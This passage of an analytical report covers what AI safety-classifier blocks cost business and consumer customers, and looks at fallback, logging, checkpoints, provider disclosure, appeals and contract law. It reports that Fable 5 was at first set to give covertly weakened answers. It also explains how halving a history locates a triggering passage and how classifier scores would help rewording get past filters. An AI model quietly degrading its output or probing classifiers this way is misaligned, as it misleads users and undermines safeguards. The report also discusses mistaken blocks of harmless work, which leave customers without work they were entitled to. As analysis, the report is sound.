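The agent can start over, which means paying for all 60 steps again. If it saved a checkpoint after step 50, it can repeat only the last ten. It can also fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists both models at $6.25 per million tokens for cache writes and $25 per million for output. The fallback credit lowers the price of the session history to 50 cents per million tokens.

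| What the customer does | Cost to finish step 61 | Extra cost caused by the block |
|---|---|---|
| No block occurs | $0.24 | None |
| Falls back to Opus with the credit | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Resumes from step 50, cache still stored | $1.47 | $1.23 |
| Falls back to Opus without the credit | $1.58 | $1.34 |
| Resumes from step 50, cache expired | $3.10 | $2.86 |
| Starts again | $5.62 | $5.38 |

The table includes the blocked attempt in every row but the first. It also assumes Opus has to generate the whole file. Server-side fallback can pass a partial answer to the second model, but Anthropic passes on only ordinary text. An agent usually creates a file through a tool call, so the 4,000 tokens would be wasted.

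Resuming from step 50 works only if the text that triggered the classifier entered the history after that step. If the agent opened the suspicious file at step 40, the checkpoint contains the file's text. Restarting from the beginning carries a similar risk, because the agent may open the same file again.

The calculations assume that both models divide text into the same number of tokens, which may not be true. In Anthropic's sample response, one short request counts as 535 input tokens on Fable 5 and 412 on Opus 4.8. If the ratio were the same for long histories, the Opus part of the fallback costs would be about a quarter lower.

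The cost of a restart has fallen since the summer. At Fable 5's prices, the first 60 steps would have cost $10.90, more than half of it for rereading the history from cache. Anthropic has since cut the price of those cached tokens by 80%.

#### The steps after the switch

Fallback with the credit is the cheapest way to finish step 61, but the session then continues on Opus. Another 20 steps of the usual size would cost about $3.20 on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, compared with $2.28 on Fable. The 92-cent difference comes from Opus's higher price for cached tokens and is almost five times the extra cost of the switch.

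The newer Opus 5.5 might be a better choice. Per million tokens, it costs $4 for fresh input, $20 for output and 20 cents for cached input. But Anthropic gives the credit only for moves to approved models, which for Fable 5.1 were Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If the same list applies to Fable 5.2, a customer who moves to Opus 5.5 has to pay $1.00 to store the history there. Finishing step 61 and the next 20 steps would still cost less, at $2.91 in total compared with $3.63 on an approved model with the credit. However, Opus 5.5 might also block the request.

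### The expected loss per session

A business deciding how much to prepare for blocks needs an average that includes the sessions that finish normally. A simple formula is

*E* = *P* × (*A* + *s* × *W* + *R*).

*E* is the expected loss per session, and *P* is the chance that a block interrupts the session. *A* is the charge for the blocked attempt. *W* is what the customer had spent on work before the block, and *s* is the share of that work the agent has to repeat. *R* is the remaining cost of recovery, including staff time, delay, weaker results and any rebuilding of the history that *s* × *W* doesn't cover.

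In the example, *A* is $0.20 and *W* is $5.18. Starting again makes *s* equal to 1, while resuming from step 50 makes it about 0.2. Suppose a programmer who costs $60 an hour takes 20 minutes to find the problem and restart the agent, so that *R* is $20. If a block interrupts 5% of sessions, the expected loss from restarting is

0.05 × ($0.20 + $5.18 + $20) = $1.27 per session.

Automatic fallback with the credit reduces this to about 1 cent, because nobody has to step in. That figure excludes the more expensive steps that follow and any loss of quality. For the security engineer in the earlier calculation, who had a 63% chance of a block in 100 requests, the cost would be about $16 without automatic fallback and 12 cents with it.

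The staff time is invented, but it would have to fall to about five minutes before the tokens cost as much as the staff time. If Anthropic refunded the 20 cents for the blocked attempt, the customer who restarts would recover less than 1% of the loss. If it also paid for repeating the 60 steps, the customer would recover about a fifth.

*W* should be an average if the block could come at any point. If each of the 60 steps is equally likely to be the last, the agent will have spent about $2.40 on average before the block. The true figure is probably higher, because blocks are more likely late in a session. The formula counts only one block per session, so a business whose agents keep retrying should replace *P* with the average number of blocks per session and calculate the repeated costs separately.

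An average can hide a rare but serious loss. A company might run 1,000 agent sessions and have little trouble with 999 of them, but one might stop halfway through moving a customer database. The company would do better to plan for that case separately than to average its cost over all 1,000 sessions.

### Measuring the tokens

#### Anthropic's records

When Anthropic falls back to another model on its own servers, the response includes a list called `usage.iterations`, which gives the model and token usage for each attempt. The top-level total covers only the attempt that produced the answer, so a customer who reads just the total will miss the blocked attempt.

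The list also includes tokens from blocked attempts that Anthropic doesn't charge for, such as a cybersecurity request stopped before the model produced any output. To calculate the charge, the customer also needs to know the refusal category and whether the model had already produced output. In a fallback response, the category appears in the marker that shows where one model took over from the other.

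Each response covers one request, so the list can't show that an agent later repeated 60 steps. A business has to attach its own session label to every request and add up the costs before and after a block. It should also save the request ID, a code beginning with "req_". yurukusa advises copying it when the block happens, because support staff can use it to find the request. The ID helps prove that a block occurred, but the customer still has to show what the block cost.

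Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each fallback-model answer as separate events, and setting an alert for a gap between the two counts. With sticky routing, a single block may lead to 200 later answers from Opus, which could hide dozens of refusals that had no fallback. The business should count those later answers separately.

#### Logs that name the wrong model

Many programs log the name of the model they requested, because that name is available before the answer arrives. Bricken and colleagues warn that these logs will be wrong whenever a different model answers.

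In the example, with server-side fallback and the credit, the top-level total for step 61 is 200,000 cached tokens and 5,000 output tokens, all from Opus. The actual charge is $0.43. If the company's software multiplies these token counts by Fable's prices, it gets $0.24, exactly what the step would have cost without a block, so the interruption would not appear in the accounts.

The error continues after the switch. The next 20 steps would appear to cost $2.28 on Fable when the company was paying $3.20 for Opus. Its quality records would also be wrong, since they would attribute Opus's successes and mistakes to Fable. Recording which model answered corrects these later errors, but the cost of the blocked attempt is still missing unless the software reads the whole list of attempts.

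#### What Inspect leaves out

Inspect is a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing how well models perform tasks. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records the model the tester requested, the model that answered, and the number of fallbacks in each task, and keeps Anthropic's list of attempts. Testers can search for every task in which a fallback occurred, which makes Inspect more useful here than an ordinary log of requests.

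Inspect's cost estimate is sometimes too low. It includes attempts that a classifier stopped partway through, so it would count the 20 cents in the example. But when a block comes before any output and a fallback follows, Inspect leaves out the blocked attempt, even in the three categories for which Anthropic charges. With a 200,000-token history on Fable 5.2, each omission lowers the estimate by 4 cents if the history is cached and $1.60 if it isn't. A tester who sets a spending limit could therefore exceed it without Inspect stopping the test.

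UK AISI says that a fallback response doesn't include the refusal category, so Inspect can't identify which blocks Anthropic charged for. But Anthropic's current documentation shows the category in the marker between the two models. The sample response Bricken and colleagues published in June lacks this field, so Inspect's documentation may describe an older format. If so, UK AISI could probably correct the estimate.

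If the tester hasn't set a price for the fallback model, Inspect uses the requested model's price and displays a warning. That would produce the same error as the company's log.

A refusal can also distort the test result. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer, so the task usually scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Testers can change a setting to count each refusal as an error instead. Anyone measuring how much ability a model loses to its safety checks should turn this setting on, or at least report the refusals beside the score.

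#### Comparing the log with the bill

Even the provider's usage figures can omit tokens it has charged for. *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results* (Nao, 2026) describes a set of OpenAI batch jobs that returned nothing and showed zero output tokens. OpenAI's cost records still showed charges of $212.40. Nao compared them with OpenAI's activity records and found 2,066,526 output tokens that had never arrived. The records also listed 98 processed requests, although Nao had submitted 34. OpenAI later gave a refund and apologised.

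That was a billing fault unrelated to any safety check, but the same comparison would work for blocks. Each month, a business can add up the charges it expects from its logs and compare the total with the invoice.

Subscribers have no such invoice, and paddo points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the formula that converts tokens into a share of a subscription's limits. A subscriber who loses a session can see that their allowance has shrunk, but can't reliably work out how much of the drop the block caused.

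### Measuring time and quality

A business can measure delay by recording when the block occurred and when the agent returned to the same point in the task. It should separately record how long a person worked on the problem. If an agent stops at midnight and gets back to that point at eight, the delay is eight hours, but someone may have spent only ten minutes on the problem.

To measure quality, the business could give a sample of tasks to both the original model and its fallback, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Blocked tasks may be harder than average, so comparing them with tasks that finished normally would be misleading. Most blocked tasks can't finish on the original model, so the sample would have to consist of similar tasks that weren't blocked.

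Block counts give only a rough upper bound on the time lost. In Zhang and colleagues' Android study, refusals ended 51 runs. Each run had a two-hour limit, so the agents spent at most 102 hours on them. The actual loss was probably much smaller, since some refusals must have come early.

The records from paddo and Nao show that one customer can measure token costs in detail, but neither gives the typical loss from a safety block. A study to estimate it would have to follow many sessions past the first block and record how each one recovered. It should include abandoned sessions, because their work is lost even though they have no restart cost.

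### Reducing the loss

#### Checkpoints

According to UK AISI, a checkpoint in Inspect contains the agent's messages, the files in its working area and a history of events. It doesn't include programs that were running at the time or changes the agent made elsewhere. If an agent has sent an email or altered a live database, restoring the checkpoint won't undo it.

Developers built most checkpoint systems to recover from crashes. Anthropic's API returns a blocked request as a successful response, so the software may not restore anything. UK AISI recently changed Inspect to retry failed tasks from the latest checkpoint, but users would first have to turn refusals into errors for this to happen after a block. Retrying from the latest checkpoint is sensible after a crash but may be a poor choice after a block, because that checkpoint is the most likely to contain the text that triggered the block.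 The customer may need to keep several checkpoints and go back to an earlier one.

The amount of work lost also depends on the interval between checkpoints. Inspect saves one every 500,000 tokens by default. If that count includes cached tokens, an agent with a 200,000-token history would save one every two or three steps. If it includes only new text, the agent in the example would reach step 61 without saving a checkpoint.

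METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, has built checkpoints into its testing system. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, they are off by default, and most of today's agents don't yet support them. With those agents, the system saves nothing even if the user turns checkpoints on.

In *Field note*, a developer on the forum of the coding tool Cursor suggests another method. The software stores each step's result under a code calculated from the step's inputs and the program's version. If someone changes step 12, the software reuses the results of steps 1 to 11 and reruns the rest. After a block, a customer could change the step that brought in the suspicious text and keep the results of all earlier steps. This suits a job with a fixed series of steps better than an agent that chooses each step as it goes.

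#### Smaller histories and separate agents

A shorter history is cheaper to rebuild and contains less text that could trigger a classifier. If the agent in the example had kept 100,000 tokens instead of 200,000, moving to Opus without the credit would cost about 63 cents less.

An agent can prepare for this by keeping notes on its progress in a file. Suppose a new session on Fable starts with 50,000 tokens of those notes and the project files it needs. Storing them costs 50 cents, and generating the interrupted file costs 20 cents. Adding 20 cents for the blocked attempt brings the total to 90 cents, which is less than the cost of resuming from step 50. The agent keeps its edits and repeats none of the earlier steps, but it may repeat a mistake that the notes don't mention.

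yurukusa recommends discussing sensitive security details in one session and carrying out the work in another. The same guide advises reading only part of a large security file, after one user's session was blocked when the agent loaded a 17,000-line blocklist. This is practical advice, though an agent that reads only the first 200 lines of a file may miss the one it needs.

Moving a subagent's short history to Opus after a block is also cheap. If a subagent with 20,000 tokens of history opens the break-in notes and gets blocked, storing that history on Opus costs 12.5 cents even without the credit.

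But every subagent needs its own instructions and has to reread its history. paddo cites a subscriber who used a five-hour allowance in 16 minutes with five subagents, and in eight minutes with eight. A customer who divides every job as a precaution could easily spend more on subagents than they would have lost to blocks.

#### Who pays for the preparation

Turning on server-side fallback takes a few lines of code for each type of request. Building checkpoints that work after a block takes much more work. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour spends 40 hours building and testing them, for a total of $2,400. Each blocked session then costs $1.23 instead of $25.38. If 5% of sessions are blocked, the company needs about 2,000 sessions to recover the $2,400. A security team blocked in 63% of its sessions would need about 160. Both numbers rise if the checkpoints need repairs. UK AISI, for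 example, has had to fix a fault that stopped Inspect from resuming work on large projects.

Expecting customers to set up fallback is therefore fairer than expecting all of them to build checkpoints. A small firm that runs 40 sessions a month would take about four years to recover the $2,400, and might sensibly accept an occasional restart instead.

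## What providers tell customers about a block

Checkpoints and fallback help only if customers know that a safety check has intervened. Otherwise they may trust a weaker model's answer. They also need to know which rule caused the block to decide whether to cut a passage, apply for verified access or use another provider. Their records should show which model answered and how much they were charged, and they need somewhere to complain if the block was a mistake.

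In three cases between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic had published information about a safety measure but did not tell users when the measure changed their answers.

### ChatGPT's safety router

On 27 September 2025, a user on X revealed that ChatGPT was sending some messages to `gpt-5-chat-safety`, a model OpenAI had not documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examines 48 exchanges from one user's conversations. Each reply's metadata identified the model that wrote it, and some replies came from the safety model instead of the one the user had selected.

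Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day by pointing to an OpenAI blog post of 2 September. According to Lex, that post had announced a routing system for moments of "acute distress", whereas Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI had therefore disclosed a form of routing, but readers of the post would not have expected it in an ordinary chat.

Lex compared two requests for a summary. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model. "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the user's name for ChatGPT, went to the safety model. Lex took this as proof that affectionate wording had caused the switch, but the two requests followed different messages, which may have affected the routing. One user's 48 exchanges also can't show how often the router intervened, but they do support the basic complaint that ChatGPT changed models without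 telling the user.

### Codex in February 2026

OpenAI disclosed more when it began rerouting requests in Codex. In its launch post of 5 February, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it warned that it might automatically send requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. The warning came near the end of a long post about the new model's abilities. The same day, OpenAI announced Trusted Access in a post aimed at the security professionals most likely to be affected. The post said they "may be impacted" by the monitors but didn't mention a switch to another model.

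Codex itself gave no warning at first. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user reports that it suddenly became slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. Someone who didn't check the logs could have spent days judging the new model by the old one's work. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user repeats what appears to be a company statement that OpenAI planned to add notices to every version of Codex.

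*add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026), a change to Codex's code dated 16 February, introduced the program's first notice. Codex then displayed a warning in each turn where a cyber check had switched the model, with directions to identity verification and an explanation of the checks. *Commit graph* (2026), a log of changes to the code, shows that OpenAI also added "Over-refusal / safety check" to the feedback options that day. On 17 February, OpenAI added a signal that other programs built on Codex could use to show their own notices.

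Users therefore had no notice inside Codex for at least 11 days after the launch. Most probably waited longer, because OpenAI put the warning in a test version first and promised it for the other versions "in the next few days".

Secrecy is a weak explanation for the delay. OpenAI's servers already reported which model had answered, and the new warning mainly compared that name with the one the user had requested. An attacker with some technical skill could have read the same logs that the user read on 12 February, so the missing notice mostly hid the switch from people who had no reason to look for it.

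### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it hid a safeguard from users. The safeguard limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model.

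Fable would still answer, but less effectively. According to the passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the prompt or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations towards or away from certain behaviour. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters. A customer who checked the logs for a different model's name, as the Codex user had done, would presumably have found nothing, because Fable had written the answer.

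Anthropic disclosed the policy at launch, in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the main announcement left it out. The paragraph was fairly specific about the methods and the small share of traffic they would affect. But few customers read a document that long, and those who did couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened a particular answer.

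Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. His objection would apply equally if Anthropic refused requests openly.

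Within 48 hours, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. On 11 June it updated the system card to describe the new behaviour and listed the change at the front. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place.

The change may have led to more interruptions for some customers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. But customers could at least see when an interruption occurred and use another model for that part of the work.

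### Whether secrecy protects the safeguards

Someone trying to get a dangerous request past a classifier has to learn from failed attempts. A visible refusal shows them that an attempt failed, so they can change something and try again. If they instead receive a plausible but weakened answer, they may not realise that a safeguard was triggered. Anthropic defended the hidden limits in June on the grounds that visible ones would make this kind of probing easier.

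How much an attacker learns depends on what the provider reveals. Suppose one passage in a 200,000-token history triggers a classifier, and the provider reports only that it blocked the request. The customer can find the passage by testing half of the history, then repeatedly halving the part that contains it. Ten requests narrow the search to about 200 tokens and contain a total of about $1.60 of fresh input at Fable 5.2's prices. This works only if the passage triggers the classifier on its own.

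An attacker can also search for the passage that triggered the block, so refusing to identify it delays them by only about ten requests. A series of blocked requests looks like probing and could lead the provider to restrict the account, which would hurt an honest customer more than an attacker using a disposable account.

Revealing the classifier's score would be much more dangerous. If the score fell from 0.93 to 0.88 after a small change in wording, an attacker would know the change had helped, even though the provider blocked both versions. They could keep rewording the prompt until a version got through. Providers have a good reason to keep scores private, and probably the exact wording of their rules too.

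Providers have less reason to hide that a safeguard intervened. Anthropic aimed its hidden limits at developers of competing models, whose staff are among the people best able to notice a weakened answer. Those staff could give Fable problems they had already solved, or compare its answers with another model's. A lone researcher with a new problem may have nothing to compare the answer with.

Secretly weakening answers can also distort research results. Suppose a researcher is measuring how well Fable writes software for training models, and Fable would normally succeed on 80% of the tasks. A hidden safeguard affects 30% of the tasks and lowers its success rate on those to 50%. The researcher would measure 71% and publish it as the model's ability. If Fable had openly refused those tasks, the researcher could have reported them separately.

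Deliberately weakened code also does harm outside tests of the model. An engineer who receives it may spend days looking for their own mistake, or abandon a design that would have worked. An open refusal also delays the engineer, but it doesn't mislead them about whether the design is sound.

Customers whom the hidden safeguard never affected could also lose confidence in their results. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic's examples concerned training infrastructure and chip design, so most such research was probably unaffected. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer had no good way to rule out the safeguard as the cause.

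Anthropic's other safeguards also weaken the case for hiding this one. Its biology and cybersecurity blocks on Fable were visible from the start, even though getting around them could do more immediate harm. Those classifiers may have been harder to evade at launch, which would fit Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to build, but the company was still willing to tell possible attackers that it had blocked them.

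### What customers learn now

Anthropic's API usually gives a short explanation along with the category of a block, but the explanation may add little. In a sample response from Anthropic, the explanation for a `cyber` block is that the request "could enable cyber harm". The customer learns the general subject, but not whether the problem was a file the agent opened or something the user typed.

Both fields can be null (empty) if the block doesn't fit a named category. Anthropic describes this as "a normal, permanent value", so waiting will not produce an explanation. In its fallback guide, Anthropic tells developers to treat such a block as a generic refusal. The customer can still try another model but has no indication of what to remove from the request.

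The response names the model that answered, but customers have to work out the charge themselves. OpenAI's guides to its cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitor explain how to handle the errors but don't mention what a stopped request costs.

Some of OpenAI's notices to users are vaguer still. An earlier version of an OpenAI help page lists the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The message doesn't identify the conversations, and OpenAI explains that recent account activity can affect which message appears. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises user complaints that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after logging out. Someone working on a page layout might therefore see a warning caused by an earlier session, and editing the current request wouldn't remove it.

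With so little information, users have to guess what triggered a block. Vaughan lists ordinary programming words such as "token" and "sync" as triggers, and recommends adding a note to the project's instructions saying that all the work is defensive. Vaughan cites no test of whether this helps. The note might even increase refusals, since Campbell and colleagues found that older models refused students more often when the students explained that they were authorised.

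#### Safety alerts

OpenAI offers developers separate alerts when its misalignment monitor flags an agent, but developers must set them up for each project. According to OpenAI, the alert contains only an ID, which the developer's software must use to retrieve the details. These include the IDs of the affected request and response, so the developer can find the work in their own records.

The alerts matter most when the monitor can flag an agent but can't stop it, as with some ways of using the API. The agent then keeps running and no error appears, so a developer who hasn't set up alerts may never learn that OpenAI had a concern.

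The retrieved alert has a "reason" field, which OpenAI says can be null, for example for zero-data-retention requests. Customers who chose the strongest privacy option may therefore get less explanation than others. When there is a reason, it describes a category of concern rather than what the agent did. ChatGPT and Codex users can often read the monitor's findings, so OpenAI evidently sometimes produces fuller explanations than it gives API customers.

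OpenAI also warns that its alerts don't form "a complete audit history". A developer can get the same "not found" error whether a record is missing, incomplete or inaccessible. A hospital that must later account for what its agent did with patient files therefore has to keep its own records.

### Appeals and response times

Providers treat most complaints about a single block as feedback and don't give the customer a decision. In April 2026, a Codex user reported being flagged for cybersecurity while making routine changes to their own software's interface. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, quotes OpenAI's reply: "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier". The report may help other users later, but OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether the flag was wrong or would be removed.

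OpenAI recommends using the thumbs-down button, where there is one, to report a mistaken block in ChatGPT, Codex or the API. If OpenAI's systems repeatedly block a request that is clearly harmless or authorised, it suggests sending support the exact message, the time and time zone, the model, the request ID and a short description of the task, without proprietary data. OpenAI doesn't state how long a reply will take.

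OpenAI gives no response time for appeals against its seven-day cybersecurity suspensions. An appeal answered after seven days would come too late to shorten the suspension, so a suspended business has to decide almost immediately whether to move its product to another provider.

Verification may get around the problem, but Vaughan reports that some users with falsely flagged accounts at times couldn't complete it. Apparently, the same flags that made them need verification also kept them from getting it.

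Customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can report false positives through a form. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the programme's Defense tier within two days, so it could presumably set a target for reviewing disputed blocks too.

Even a fast appeal would rarely save the interrupted session. Anthropic's fallback credit expires after five minutes, and an agent's owner will usually want to resume work well before a person has reviewed the block. Appeals are more useful for contesting repeated blocks and suspensions, or for claiming a refund.

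Customers also have little basis for judging whether a complaint is likely to succeed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish false-positive rates regularly. Anthropic gave an average intervention rate when it launched Fable 5 and a percentage reduction when it narrowed the biology classifier. Customers can't tell from such occasional figures whether the checks have become more or less accurate since.

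The providers could publish how many complaints they receive, how many they uphold and how long they take to respond. The share upheld would not measure the false-positive rate. If a provider made 10,000 mistaken blocks, received 100 complaints and upheld 90, the upheld complaints would account for less than 1% of its mistakes. Response times would help a suspended business decide whether to wait for an appeal or start moving its product to another provider.

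## What contracts and the law require

A business that loses a session to a mistaken block will rarely have a strong legal claim, because its provider never promised to answer every request. Consumers in the EU and the UK have stronger rights, but the sums at stake are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on whether a provider can charge for a request that its safety check blocked by mistake.

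### When providers may block or suspend

Most API customers are businesses, and all but the largest usually accept the provider's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend all or part of its service if it reasonably believes that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking its rules. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and Google's cloud terms (2025) give those companies similar powers. xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) now signs its business contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also give it an express right to block individual inputs and outputs.

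| Provider | Date of the terms | Main grounds for acting | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | As of November 2026 | Reasonable belief in a violation; a risk to the service; legal limits | Reasonable efforts to give written notice |
| Google Cloud | October 2025 | A violation left uncorrected for 24 hours; urgent risks | A request to correct the violation, but none before an urgent suspension |
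| OpenAI | May 2025 | A violation; legal limits; a security emergency | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless it must act at once |
| SpaceXSI | October 2026 | Reasonable belief in a violation | None before a block; usually two business days to fix the problem before a suspension |

OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such documents, the newer version has much the same grounds for suspension.

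Anthropic's suspension clause doesn't mention single requests, so it is unclear whether a classifier block counts as a suspension of "any portion" of the service. If it does, Anthropic isn't liable for the consequences, but it needs one of the listed grounds and should try to give written notice. For blocks inside the safety margin, Anthropic would struggle to show a reasonable belief that each customer was breaking a rule, because it knows that most of those requests are innocent. It might instead argue that such requests put the service at risk.

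If a block isn't a suspension, Anthropic doesn't need contractual grounds for it. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that it will be uninterrupted. This reading seems more natural for a block that lasts one request, but it leaves the customer with less recourse.

Customers also have to be careful about how they respond to a blocked request. OpenAI's agreement and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) both forbid bypassing safety measures. Removing an irrelevant passage from the request is probably safe, since OpenAI recommends narrower requests. But software that rewords a request 50 times until one version gets through could look like a breach, even if the request was harmless.

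### What the provider promises and what it will repay

OpenAI and SpaceXSI both promise that their services will broadly match their documentation. This promise is of limited help to customers whose requests are interrupted by safety checks, because the documentation describes those checks. If OpenAI's guide warns that a check may stop a streamed answer, a stopped answer matches the guide. The promise would be more useful if a provider departed from its documentation, for example by charging for a block it had listed as free.

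SpaceXSI's version also excludes faults "resulting from" the customer's input. The company could argue that this exclusion covers every block its system makes after reading a prompt. Where the promise applies, SpaceXSI only has to try to fix the problem or, if that is impracticable, let the customer leave with a refund of unused prepaid fees.

OpenAI also agrees to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and customers then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. A new classifier that blocked most requests in a customer's field might qualify, although OpenAI could argue that the service as a whole still did as much as before. Leaving could also be expensive, because under the 2025 agreement any unpaid minimum commitment falls due when the contract ends, unless the customer ends it for cause.

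Anthropic, SpaceXSI and OpenAI (in its 2025 agreement) all cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's exclusions include lost data and the cost of buying a substitute service, so a customer who finished an interrupted job on a competitor's model probably could not recover the cost. OpenAI and SpaceXSI make exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct; Anthropic does not, though its clause applies only as far as the law permits.

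#### Prepaid credits

Many customers prepay by buying credits. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credits are non-refundable and expire after a year or when the customer closes the account. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) have the same one-year limit but allow refunds where the law requires them, as does xAI's *Billing* page.

These rules mainly stop customers from turning unused credits back into cash. They don't clearly prevent a customer from disputing how many credits a blocked request used. Customers who pay by invoice have 30 days to dispute an invoice under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, while Google requires them to complain before the payment date. Google refunds its billing errors only as credit.

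#### Anthropic's statement about failed requests

Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* stated in late October 2026 that "Failed requests aren't charged." By then, Anthropic had been charging for a month for some requests that were blocked before producing any output. The statement is consistent with this practice only if a blocked request doesn't count as failed. Anthropic's API does report blocked requests as successful, but a customer who receives an empty answer is unlikely to consider the request successful.

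A customer could therefore argue that Anthropic promised not to charge for blocks. Anthropic would reply that its more detailed developer documentation sets out the charge, and that a general help page doesn't override it. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it, but under Anthropic's contract neither side counts as the author. The help page may not be part of the contract, but it could still support a complaint that Anthropic misled people about the charge.

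The customer's second argument concerns the timing of the charge. Under Anthropic's contract, a change to its published rates takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it, or sooner if the customer receives notice. Anthropic announced on 24 September that it was resuming these charges. If this was a change of rates, a customer who received no notice may have owed nothing for such blocks until 24 October. Anthropic could answer that it had only ended a waiver, since the price per token stayed the same. Both of the customer's arguments are stronger than a general complaint about unfairness because they rest on Anthropic's own words, but neither is certain to succeed.

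### Why uptime guarantees miss refusals

Some cloud contracts promise that a service will be available for a minimum share of each month. Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, sets this minimum at 99.5% for most Gemini models. If Google misses the target, it credits the customer 10% to 50% of that month's bill for the service. The customer must claim the credit within 30 days and supply log files.

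Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return an error code in the 500s for at least five consecutive minutes. The agreement doesn't mention refusals. A refusal returned with code 200 would presumably count as a working request and so wouldn't reduce measured uptime. The service could still score 100% in a month when a filter blocked every question a biologist asked. A code such as 403, which OpenAI uses when it stops an agent, wouldn't count toward downtime either.

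A fault in a safety filter can produce real errors. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026) reproduces a notice that a change to the filter behind all Gemini models raised error rates for 118 minutes on 27 February. This incident alone would not have earned anyone a credit under the June rules. Even if all 118 minutes had counted as downtime, uptime over February's 40,320 minutes would have been 99.7%.

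A large customer could try to negotiate a separate guarantee that limits mistaken blocks. The two sides could agree on a few hundred harmless prompts from the customer's own work and run them each month. The provider would give the customer a credit if it blocked more than an agreed share. Agreeing on the prompts in advance would keep the customer from triggering blocks on purpose to get the credit.

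### Consumers

People who pay for ChatGPT or Claude for private use have rights that a provider's terms can't remove. In the EU, these come from the Digital Content Directive (2019/770), which member states have applied through their own laws since January 2022. A digital service must match its contract and meet the standard consumers can reasonably expect, including how well it functions and whether it stays available. If the service falls short, the provider must fix it. If the provider doesn't, the consumer can claim a price reduction, or end the contract if the fault is more than minor.

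The directive doesn't mention safety checks, so a court would have to decide what people can reasonably expect from a chatbot. They should expect it to refuse to help with nerve agents and perhaps to make an occasional mistake, but they would not expect it to switch models when they type "hello!". A warning on a help page probably wouldn't lower the standard, because the provider has to tell the consumer specifically how the service falls short and get separate, express agreement.

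Even a successful claim would recover little. If mistaken blocks made a quarter of a $20 monthly subscription useless, the price reduction would be about $5. The directive may matter more when a provider widens its checks during a subscription. The contract must give a valid reason for such a change. If the change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the consumer can usually end the contract without charge within 30 days.

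Someone who uses an API for a hobby is harder to classify. Anthropic states in its commercial terms that the service is not for consumer use, but under EU law, consumer status depends on whether the person was acting for business purposes. That statement alone may therefore not deprive a hobbyist of consumer rights.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate rules for digital content and for services, and it isn't settled which set covers a chatbot subscription. The difference could decide a case, because digital content must be of satisfactory quality however careful the supplier was, while the supplier of a service mainly has to use reasonable care and skill. Under the service rules, a provider that had tested its classifier properly might not be liable for a mistaken block. Under either set, the consumer may get a price reduction if the provider can't correct the problem.

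US federal law regulates honesty more than quality. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which include misleading statements and omissions that would affect a reasonable customer's decisions. A provider that openly charges for blocked requests doesn't break this rule just because its classifier blocked them by mistake. Secretly weakening an answer, as Anthropic first planned to do with some requests to Fable 5, would be easier to challenge. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a lengthy technical document, but the Commission has long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. Only the Commission can enforce section 5, so customers can sue only under other laws, such as state consumer law.

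### Businesses

#### The United States

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and it also governed OpenAI's under the 2025 agreement. California courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, so a provider with discretion over what to block must use it honestly. But in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that this duty can't forbid something the contract expressly allows.

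A classifier error that the provider did not intend is therefore unlikely to be bad faith. A customer would have a better case if a provider knew that its classifier kept flagging a particular harmless request, could easily have fixed the error, and left it in place to collect the charges. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this.

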